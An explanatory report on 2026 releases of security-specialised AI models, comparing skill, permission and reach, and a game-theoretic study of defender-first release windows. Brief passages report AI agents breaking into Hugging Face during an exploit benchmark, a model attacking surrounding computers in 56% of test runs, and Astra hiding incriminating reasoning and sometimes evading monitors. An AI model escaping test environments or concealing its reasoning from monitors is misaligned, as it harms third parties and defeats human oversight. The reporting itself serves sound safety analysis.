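# Competing Releases of AI Models for Cybersecurity and the Balance Between Attackers and Defenders

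## What is a security-specialised model, and why does the order of release matter?

A security-specialised model is an AI model that a company trains, tunes or offers mainly for finding, testing and fixing security flaws in software. It is a large language model, the kind of system that powers ChatGPT. Given a program, it reads and runs the code, looks for places where the program might break and tests them. Early examples include Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, and GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI released on 14 April. According to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026), OpenAI had released four such models that year by November.

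Companies usually limit who can use these models because attackers and defenders use the same methods. A security tester, for example, may break into a server with the owner's permission to see how far an intruder could get. General-purpose AI models therefore refuse many security requests, including legitimate ones. How much harm or good a release does also depends on its timing, which is easier to explain by following a single flaw.

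### From flaw to fix

Postbox is an invented program that lets websites accept uploaded files. It is open source, so anyone may read its code, and two volunteers maintain it. (Small teams are normal in open source. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year.) About three thousand organisations run Postbox, including a hosting company, a clinic and a town council. Years ago, one of the volunteers wrote a routine that accepts an uploaded file's stated size without checking it. If a file overstates its size, Postbox sends back extra data from the server's memory, possibly including passwords. A software flaw like this, which someone can use to break the software's security, is called a vulnerability.

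On 1 March a security researcher finds the flaw in Postbox. The volunteers who maintain it do not know about the flaw, so it is a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. Nobody knows whether a criminal found it last year. To show that the problem is real, the researcher writes an exploit, meaning working code or steps that use a vulnerability to cause harm, and runs it against a copy of Postbox on her own laptop.

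A serious attack often needs more than one flaw. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two that its model GPT-5.6-Cyber found in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. One let an attacker read and overwrite memory belonging to other parts of the program, and the other let the attacker escape the sandbox that V8 uses to contain such damage. Security researchers call a sequence like this an exploit chain.

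If the Postbox researcher published the flaw now, she would warn users and criminals on the same day. She instead chooses coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately to the maintainers and publishing it after an agreed delay, in this case ninety days. OpenAI also used coordinated disclosure for the V8 flaws. It reported them to Google, which issued a fix and gave the more fully described flaw a number, CVE-2026-15903, in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

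The volunteers write a patch, test it and release it on 1 April. The flaw is now an N-day, a publicly known vulnerability that some systems have not yet patched. The researcher's write-up is still two months off, but the flaw can already be found by patch diffing, which means comparing software before and after a fix. With Postbox this takes minutes, because the old routine relies on the stated size and the new one measures it. The comparison takes far more skill when a company publishes only compiled code, the form that machines run. But OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) lists analysing compiled software without its source code among the abilities of GPT-5.4-Cyber, so a model of that sort would presumably help with patch diffing too.

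The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on the systems that need it. A hosting company might install a patch the same night, while a clinic waits until June for a contractor and a council running a customised version never installs it. Slow patching is common. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government finding that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. For the clinic and the council, the release of the fix increases the risk of attack for a while, because more people now know where to look for the flaw.

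AI tools have sped up finding vulnerabilities more than fixing them. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that the bottleneck had moved from discovery to patching. A vulnerability report protects nobody until someone has confirmed the flaw, worked out its impact, written and tested a fix, coordinated the disclosure and got people to install the fix.

### Skill, permission and reach

People use "cyber model" for quite different products. Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that happens to be very good at security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the page for the programme that gave selected organisations access to the model, attributes its security skill to broader ability, because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find and fix vulnerabilities in it. Anthropic's own testers were most worried about the model's ability to exploit flaws after finding them. *Measuring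 LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of exploits and join these into complete attacks, and gives this as a main reason for the limited release.

Other products change what a model will agree to do. Filters around a model block some requests, and training makes the model itself decline some of those that get through. Makers tune a cyber-permissive model to refuse fewer security requests, which does not necessarily make it more skilled. The clearest case is the May 2026 preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says it was "primarily trained to be more permissive" and was not expected to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 across the board. OpenAI compared the models' responses to a request for a working exploit for an already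 public flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined. For a vetted user, it wrote the exploit but would not try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool for running the exploit against live systems and tested it locally on a vulnerable demonstration service.

In June, OpenAI released the "full version" of GPT-5.5-Cyber. It scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. The gain was smaller, from 81.8% to 85.6%, on CyberGym, which tests only whether a model can reproduce known flaws. Within seven weeks, the same product name had covered first a model that refused less, then one that was also better at writing exploits, so comparisons of cyber models by name would miss the change in skill.

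OpenAI's figures for the next model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, allow a comparison of permission with skill. The company put together sensitive requests, such as building exploit chains and getting round login checks, and counted how often each model went along with them:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, with normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders, filters removed | 2.0% |
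| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests, so nearly all the refusals must come from the general model itself. The skill results were mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat the general model on ExploitGym and on a test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on a test that also marks the written report, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter write-ups. The general model also did better on a harder exploit-writing test under the standard step limit, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit. These results suggest that approved customers in August mostly gained permission rather than skill. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, looks more like a gain in skill, since Shao reports that OpenAI says it outperforms the general GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks.

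A company can also change a model's reach, the number of people who may use it, without changing the model itself. Anthropic started Glasswing with eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations. In April, OpenAI planned access for thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, though only the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber itself. It released GPT-6 Cyber first to a few approved customers in Daybreak Red, the upper tier of its access programme, and said the rest of the tier would get it over the following weeks. Google's Fairwind Program changes permission for a limited group by giving vetted defenders its general Gemini 4 Argon model without the security guardrails.

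A more skilled model helps the researcher find the flaw in Postbox earlier, perhaps in March instead of never. An attacker with the same model also finds the flaw sooner, and turns the published patch into an exploit faster. Keeping the model away from attackers prevents this, but they still benefit indirectly, because every flaw that defenders find and fix becomes an N-day that attackers can use against organisations like the council.

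Permission matters most to people who follow the rules. When the researcher needs an exploit to convince the volunteers and a model refuses, she or he applies for verification and waits. A criminal who is refused can turn to a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives a comparable capability. If no substitute exists, looser refusals give the criminal the missing capability. That is why OpenAI ties its permissive models to identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations.

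Wider access might include Postbox's two volunteers, who would probably not have made a list of about fifty large organisations. It also creates more accounts to steal or misuse, and OpenAI told individual Daybreak users to adopt hardware security keys from September. None of this helps the clinic much if its contractor doesn't come until June.

### The offence-defence balance

Whether a release helps one side more than the other is a question about the offence-defence balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. The idea comes from military studies. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Critics had objected that nobody could measure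 the balance, but Glaser and Kaufmann thought this objection was exaggerated.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) applied the idea to attacks on software vulnerabilities and asked how the balance changes as both sides spend more. In their simple models, extra spending favours attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) extended the concept to how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers relative to defenders, and this version fits a released model fairly well. Murphy and Stone add a warning that applies to the council. Comparing costs assumes that defenders will spend the money, but many organisations spend very little until after an attack.

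Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that the "offence-defence balance" can refer to the temptation to attack, the extent of the damage, or how open a country is to coercion, as well as to the relative cost of attack and defence. Lohn doubts that it is very useful to work out which side is ahead, since the aim is to push the balance towards defence either way. For decisions about releasing models, relative cost is the most practical meaning, because a model first changes the price of skilled work.

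A made-up example shows why the order of release matters. Say an attacker needs £20,000 of labour to break into systems that run Postbox, and defenders need £40,000 to find the flaw, fix it and install the fix. The ratio of the attacker's cost to the defenders' is one half. If a company gives a new model to defenders only and their cost falls to £20,000, the ratio rises to one. When attackers later obtain a comparable model and their cost falls to £10,000, the ratio returns to one half, but the defenders keep whatever fixes they made in between.

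### Four answers to the release question

That stretch in between is the head start, the time during which defenders have a capability that attackers lack. A company tries to create one with a defender-first window, a period when selected defenders can use a model before everyone else. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* asked whether Glasswing's members could fix the internet "before others catch up". One way for others to catch up is a follower release, in which a rival company releases a comparable security model soon after the first. This may equip defenders whom the first company left out. It may also shorten the head start if the rival checks its customers less carefully, thieves get into its accounts, or the first company loosens its own terms to keep up. Any of this can happen without the rival's model reaching the general public.

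Companies and scholars have proposed roughly four ways to release such models. Anthropic restricts access first, to give the defenders of the most important software "a head start", because, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* quotes the company, "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". OpenAI argues for broad vetted access. It does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and would let in as many legitimate defenders as it can verify. The two approaches may differ less in practice, since Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, observed that OpenAI's best security tools still required an application, much like Glasswing. The case for open release draws on an older argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire. *The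 Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* summarises his view that public knowledge of software code helps defenders more than hackers, since flaws are hard to keep secret and knowing about them prompts programmers to fix them. Swire was writing about code, however, and publishing a model that writes exploits is different. The fourth option is to withhold the model altogether. OpenAI did this for a time in August 2026, when it delayed its Astra model after safety tests showed what Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) called "critical hacking abilities". By November it was widening its early tests of Astra among defenders, which is a form of restricting first. Anthropic, in a statement on security incidents, supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development".

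## How closely have AI companies followed one another's security models?

Anthropic and OpenAI took turns releasing security models through most of 2026, often a month or less apart. OpenAI was already running a restricted programme for security work in February, two months before Anthropic released Mythos Preview.

On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Fortune (2026) reported. The framework grades dangerous abilities and sets the protection each grade needs. High is the grade below Critical. On the same day, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a trial in which security professionals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals. Those who needed "even more cyber capable or permissive models" could express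 interest in a separate, invitation-only programme.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 61 days later. The table lists the main releases, the time since an earlier release by the rival, and whether each release mainly changed skill, permission or reach.

| Date (2026) | Company | Release | Time since a rival's release | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI | Trusted Access for Cyber, with GPT-5.3-Codex | – | Permission |
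| 7 April | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 61 days after Trusted Access for Cyber | Skill, for about fifty organisations |
| 14 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber | 7 days after Mythos Preview | Permission and reach, plus analysis of compiled software |
| 7 May | OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | 30 days after Mythos Preview | Permission |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 33 days after the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview | Reach and price |
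| 22 June | OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version | 13 days after Mythos 5 | Skill |
| 10 August | OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 62 days after Mythos 5 | Mostly permission |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 86 days after Mythos 5 | Skill |
| 6 October | Anthropic | Larger Cyber Verification Program | 33 days after GPT-6 Astra | Permission and reach |
| 5 November | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | 30 days after the larger verification programme | Skill |
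| November | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | At most 25 days after GPT-6 Cyber | Skill |

These are announcement dates, and access did not always begin on the same day. Many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, while OpenAI first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. The seven-day gap between the announcements therefore understates how far ahead Glasswing's members were of OpenAI's customers.

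Google is harder to place in the sequence. Shao reports that it first emphasised a lightweight, cheap model that could scan large codebases repeatedly, and later opened Fairwind to vetted defenders. With the scanner, Google bet on checking code often, which is only a loose response to Mythos. Fairwind looks much more like the Anthropic and OpenAI programmes.

### What each release changed

GPT-5.4-Cyber was a version of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI already sold, fine-tuned (given extra training) to refuse less security work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) lists the analysis of compiled software as an ability that standard GPT-5.4 lacked, so the new model gained some skill too. But OpenAI did not claim that it matched Mythos Preview. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI could offer defenders a similar kind of product, but it may not have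 been as capable.

Anthropic's June release mainly widened access. In April it had said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to offer models of that class to everyone once it had good enough safeguards. It released one to the public 63 days later. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) noted that Anthropic had at first thought the model too dangerous to release. The public version, Fable 5, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor requests to Fable 5 and pass those about security, biology and some other subjects to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing members got Mythos 5 with the security classifiers removed.

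Anthropic told these members to expect a model comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. The bigger change was in price. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and a million tokens of input cost $10 with Mythos 5, down from $25 with Mythos Preview, so more of the organisations on the list can afford long searches through big programs.

Members at first had access to Mythos 5 only briefly. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw both models, which returned on 1 July. Only a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

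OpenAI released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June, during that interruption, so Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* compared it with a model that customers could not use that day. OpenAI reported its highest single-model score yet on CyberGym, but that benchmark covers only known flaws and cannot show which model is better overall. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests long searches for flaws in complex software, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 69.8%, against 63.1% for GPT-5.5, so the full version did add skill.

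Permission and skill are easiest to confuse in the August results. OpenAI's test counts how often a model responds to sensitive requests, so GPT-5.6-Cyber's score of 95.0%, against 1.5% for the safeguarded GPT-5.6 Sol, doesn't mean it is more than sixty times as capable. In one example, someone asks for a tool that bypasses the password store on a Mac and unlocks the cookies saved by Chrome. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, while GPT-5.5-Cyber declined, as did Sol with and without its filters. The score goes up whenever a model stops declining, and going by OpenAI's description, it would apparently go up by as much even if the resulting tool were mediocre.

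Sol beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, the harder exploit-writing test, in which a model must turn a flaw in V8 into a full exploit. Sol evidently writes exploits in a controlled test but refuses requests like the one about the Mac. OpenAI also gave both models the same grade, High, after deciding that the specialised training had not improved GPT-5.6-Cyber enough for it to reach Critical.

The 95% figure is still useful to an approved customer, because a refusal is as much of an obstacle as a lack of ability. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished in under a day work that earlier models had failed to complete over weeks of intermittent effort. He credited better reasoning as well as fewer refusals. OpenAI chose to publish this customer testimonial, so it is weak evidence of how typical his experience was.

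GPT-6 Cyber brought a clearer change in skill. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, describes it as a version of GPT-6 Astra, the general model that OpenAI had released in September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) relays an ExploitGym score of 48.5%, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 39.5% in June, but GPT-5.6-Cyber was almost certainly not worse, because OpenAI reported in August that it beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym. By then OpenAI had rebuilt the test in a more isolated environment, after its agents working on ExploitGym in July broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Scores from before and after the rebuild are probably not comparable.

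The result on Linux, the system that runs most servers, was more striking. GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 in July with the same research tools. The comparison leaves out Astra, the generation between them, so an unknown part of the gain comes from Astra's general improvement and would have existed without any security training. Shao reports that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks, which suggests that the security training also helped.

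OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* also advertised that the company had trained the model to stay within the scope a researcher sets, for example by attacking only the servers that the owner has agreed to include. This was a selling point after the Hugging Face incident.

Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 followed later in November. It scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a security test, which is a meaningful improvement on the 61.7% scored by Mythos 5.1, a version that Anthropic had released to a small set of vetted organisations before October. Anthropic also listed a score of 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but according to a footnote, each company's scores come from different tasks, so the fifteen-point lead over OpenAI may not be meaningful.

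### OpenAI holds Astra back

OpenAI also slowed down one release during this period. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and write working zero-day exploits, of every level of severity, for many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. Such a model could find the flaw in Postbox, write the exploit and then attack the much better defended browser or operating system next to it.

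OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent (a program that acts on its own through tools). It also promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, it limited who could use a finished model, whereas OpenAI slowed Astra's development.

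The delay had a second cause, which OpenAI describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company paused reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. It did so after the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part, and used the time to isolate its research computers better. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

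OpenAI kept releasing security models in the meantime. GPT-5.6-Cyber came out on 10 August, three days after the Astra announcement. OpenAI graded it High, so the rules for Critical models did not prevent its release.

By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen some of the answers in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had only recently become public. Astra again did far better than Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. When experts tested it against a hardened browser and operating system, it broke through both.

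OpenAI released Astra because it had become more confident in its safeguards, not because the danger had turned out to be smaller. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful security requests that testers had disguised to get past its defences, compared with 59% for Sol. The company set a stricter limit for accounts that looked risky. It also turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding computers when it could not solve the problem. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to do this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI then limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, with wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its programme.

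OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of Daybreak organisations got access first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI had not announced a release date before the warning, so outsiders cannot tell how long it delayed the release. But it held back while Anthropic was already selling Fable 5 to the public, which is some evidence that it was not simply racing.

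There are reasons for caution about the decision to go ahead, since OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged for itself that the safeguards were enough. One safeguard is a system that reads the model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the launch, reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information into that reasoning, and that it sometimes got past the monitors when testers told it to. The model had therefore become harder to monitor, even though its release relied more on monitoring.

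### Is "imitation" the right word?

If one company imitated another, its release would have differed in some way, such as in timing or form, without the rival's release. Outsiders cannot observe what companies would have done in 2026 without Mythos Preview, so the evidence is indirect.

The seven days in April are the best-known argument that OpenAI imitated Anthropic, and many writers accepted it. Willison wrote on 14 April that GPT-5.4-Cyber appeared to be "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos". Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) used the phrase "Anthropic envy", but also said that a safer pattern of releasing dangerous models was emerging. In September, Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) said that the staged launch "echoes" Anthropic's handling of Mythos. These writers seem to have relied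 mainly on the public dates and products, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the dates themselves. Willison also admitted to having missed the February programme, which is the main evidence against imitation.

The companies' own claims about their models are better evidence that they watch each other closely. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it said the model had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world", and OpenAI announced its record CyberGym score thirteen days later. Semafor reports that OpenAI said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic then included GPT-6 Cyber in its own table. This rivalry could easily lead a company to make an announcement earlier.

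Imitation explains the products less well. In February, OpenAI had already offered identity checks and a route to more permissive models, and GPT-5.4-Cyber largely matches that offer. OpenAI probably could not have trained the model, tested it and designed several tiers of access in the week after 7 April. OpenAI did not mention Anthropic or Mythos in the announcement. It described the model as preparation for stronger ones that it expected to release over the next few months. The first of these, GPT-5.5, arrived about nine days later.

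OpenAI's later security models also follow the release schedule of its general models. The GPT-5.5-Cyber preview came two weeks after GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared in July and its Cyber version on 10 August, and GPT-6 Cyber came two months after Astra. OpenAI's schedule would be less regular if it were mainly reacting to Anthropic, though Anthropic could still have affected individual dates.

The release schedule reflects a rise in skill that began before Mythos. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden piece of text to find. GPT-5 solved 27% of them in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November, five months before Glasswing. Skill also rose in models that OpenAI did not build for security. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack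 in 7 of 10 attempts, up from 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's general model Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench without its safeguards, higher than Mythos 5.1, the restricted model Anthropic had reserved for vetted organisations.

OpenAI at first defined its approach to releasing such models in opposition to Anthropic's rather than copying it. Its action plan, published between GPT-5.4-Cyber and the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview, argued against both unrestricted release and confining these abilities to "a small number of selected organizations". That phrase brings Glasswing to mind without naming it.

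Since then the two companies' approaches have become more similar. Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and in October it opened three tiers of access for which security teams can apply, much as OpenAI had done in April. OpenAI started Astra's advanced security work with a small group of testers, much as Anthropic had started Mythos Preview. Each may have learned from the other, but they also faced the same problem. Axios reported in August that defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic had also promised to let security professionals apply for access when it announced Glasswing, a week before OpenAI added its tiers but two months after OpenAI's first trial.

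The companies' stated motives suggest that they were anticipating the spread of cyber-capable models more than imitating each other. In February, OpenAI justified Trusted Access partly by saying that many providers would soon have such models, including open-weight ones that anyone could download and run. In April, Anthropic justified Glasswing by how quickly others would reach the same level. Both planned to equip defenders before that happened. Firms that reason this way will release similar products at similar times even if neither copies the other. However, companies have an interest in describing a commercial race as foresight.

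Mythos Preview most likely affected when OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, perhaps by a few weeks, and had much less effect on what the model could do. Asking a follower such as OpenAI to postpone a Cyber model would mostly postpone the extra permission, because much of the skill is in the general model underneath. To hold back the skill, a company has to hold back the general model too, as OpenAI did with Astra for a few weeks.

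## When does giving both sides the same model favour the attacker?

A gap of a few weeks between rival releases matters only if attackers or defenders can get much done in that time. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify this by treating the release of a security model as a game. An AI company first decides how long to keep its new model from attackers. A defender and an attacker then race over the same software flaws, each with the best model they can get.

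The company can release the model to everyone at once, give it to the defender now and the attacker some weeks later, or hold it back from both. Anyone without the new model keeps using the previous one. The company's main decision is how long the defender should have the new model before the attacker gets it.

### The race over one flaw

The game runs for 48 rounds of seven days. Each side takes one action a week and can retry a failed action the next week. The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch on about 11% of systems a week, so every system has it after nine weeks. Landolt and colleagues took the nine weeks from industry figures, and no AI model in the game makes installation faster.

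The attacker has less to do than the defender. It must find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Each attack does one unit of damage times the share of systems still unpatched. Once the patch ships, the attacker can also find the flaw by comparing the patched code with the old version, instead of searching for it from scratch.

How fast each side moves depends on its model. The table gives the estimated chance that an action succeeds in a given week with Mythos Preview and with Claude Opus 4.6, the previous Anthropic model in the game.

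| Action | Who takes it | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Both | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | Attacker | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Turn a shipped patch into an exploit | Attacker | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | Defender | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | Defender | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Every rate improved, but the attacker's improved most. The chance of writing an exploit nearly doubled, while the chances of writing and of testing a patch each rose by a little under 30%.

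An action with a 0.31 chance of success each week takes 1/0.31 weeks on average, or about 3.2. Adding up the steps gives a rough estimate of how long each side takes. With Mythos Preview on both sides, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks to have a working exploit. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks to ship a patch, where the final 1 is the week spent shipping. The attacker therefore has an exploit about three weeks before the patch is available, and the last systems are not safe until around week 19.

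If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, it needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 11.7 weeks. The patch now ships a week and a half before the exploit is ready, and about a sixth of systems have installed it by then. If every step took its average time, total damage would fall from about 7.6 units to 3.1, all of it to systems whose owners had not yet installed the available patch.

Individual races can differ from these averages. Even with Mythos Preview, the defender has about a one in nine chance of not finding the flaw within six weeks. Landolt and colleagues therefore solved the full game, in which each side picks its best action every week based on the other's progress.

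### Better models on both sides

Landolt and colleagues first gave both sides the same model and repeated the game with five models, from OpenAI's older GPT-4o up to Mythos Preview. Attack frequency, which appears to mean the share of weeks in which the attacker strikes, rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's losses barely changed, falling from 13.8 units to 13.2. They call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who runs to stay in the same place.

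An equal upgrade therefore favours the attacker only in that attacks become about a quarter more frequent. But total losses fall by 4%, presumably because patches also arrive sooner and each attack reaches fewer exposed systems.

Landolt and colleagues blame the attacker's shorter list of tasks. Their own rates suggest that this is only part of the explanation, because with the two oldest models the defender wins the race on average:

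| Model on both sides | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

The older models were much better at patching than at writing exploits, which made up for the defender's extra steps. Newer models have closed most of that gap, and the attacker has taken the lead. A future model that improved mainly at writing and testing patches could return the lead to the defender. Landolt and colleagues also found that the rates for patch testing and patch writing had the largest effect on the defender's losses, ahead of the rate for finding flaws, the skill companies usually advertise.

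This effect has a limit. If a model succeeded at every action on the first try, the attacker would still need two weeks and the defender four, followed by nine weeks of installation. Under the rules of the game, the attacker would therefore be ahead even if both sides had a perfect model.

Installing patches faster would help defenders in a way that better models cannot. With two flaws and slow installation, patch diffing accounted for as much as 54% of the attacker's exploits, but none once patches reached every system within about 16 days. Judging by the British figures on update policies, few organisations install patches that quickly.

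### How long should the window be?

When only the defender had Mythos Preview, its losses fell from 13.2 units to 9.5 and attack frequency fell from 0.34 to 0.26. But delaying wide release costs the company sales. With that cost set at 0.05 units a week, the company's best delay was 24 weeks with two flaws in play, which gave an attack frequency of 0.27, and 12 weeks with one flaw.

Both windows are slightly longer than the time the defender needs to ship its patches, about 10 weeks for one flaw and 20 weeks for two flaws handled in turn. This makes sense because once a patch is out, the attacker can diff it with any model, so withholding the newest one protects less. The results also suggest that the best window gets longer as the number of flaws grows.

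The game cannot show how much longer. Landolt and colleagues modelled at most three flaws, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of flaws, and their main results use one or two. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws. A defender limited to one action a week would need more than fifty years to do the same. Real attackers and defenders run many copies of a model at once, so both probably move much faster than one action a week, though installing the fixes might not speed up as much.

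### How reliable are the numbers?

Nobody has measured the weekly success rates. Landolt and colleagues got them from a panel of five AI "experts", including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The panel estimated the rates from benchmark results and the companies' own reports on their models. Lorenz and Fritz, who also co-wrote *The Oracle's Gambit*, developed this method in *Scalable Delphi* (2026). In their tests, on questions about cybersecurity risk and rising sea levels, such panels agreed with human experts on most quantities, and their estimates correlated strongly with known answers (0.91 to 0.98).

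These are good results, but the tests with known answers are easier to trust than the estimates made in the game. No one knows how often a defender with Mythos Preview succeeds in testing a patch in a given week, so that estimate can't be checked. Five characters played by the same model may also make the same mistakes, in which case the differences between their estimates understate the uncertainty.

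Landolt and colleagues checked whether errors of the expected size would change the answer. For each step from one model to the next, they drew 150 random sets of rates from the panel's range of estimates. A defender-first window was the company's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the step, and in 95% for Mythos Preview. The general case for a window therefore looks fairly solid within the game.

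The window's length of 168 days is much less certain. Landolt and colleagues found no public data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values and chose one for which the answer was neither "release now" nor "wait as long as possible". A higher cost gives a shorter window. They say that the game identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

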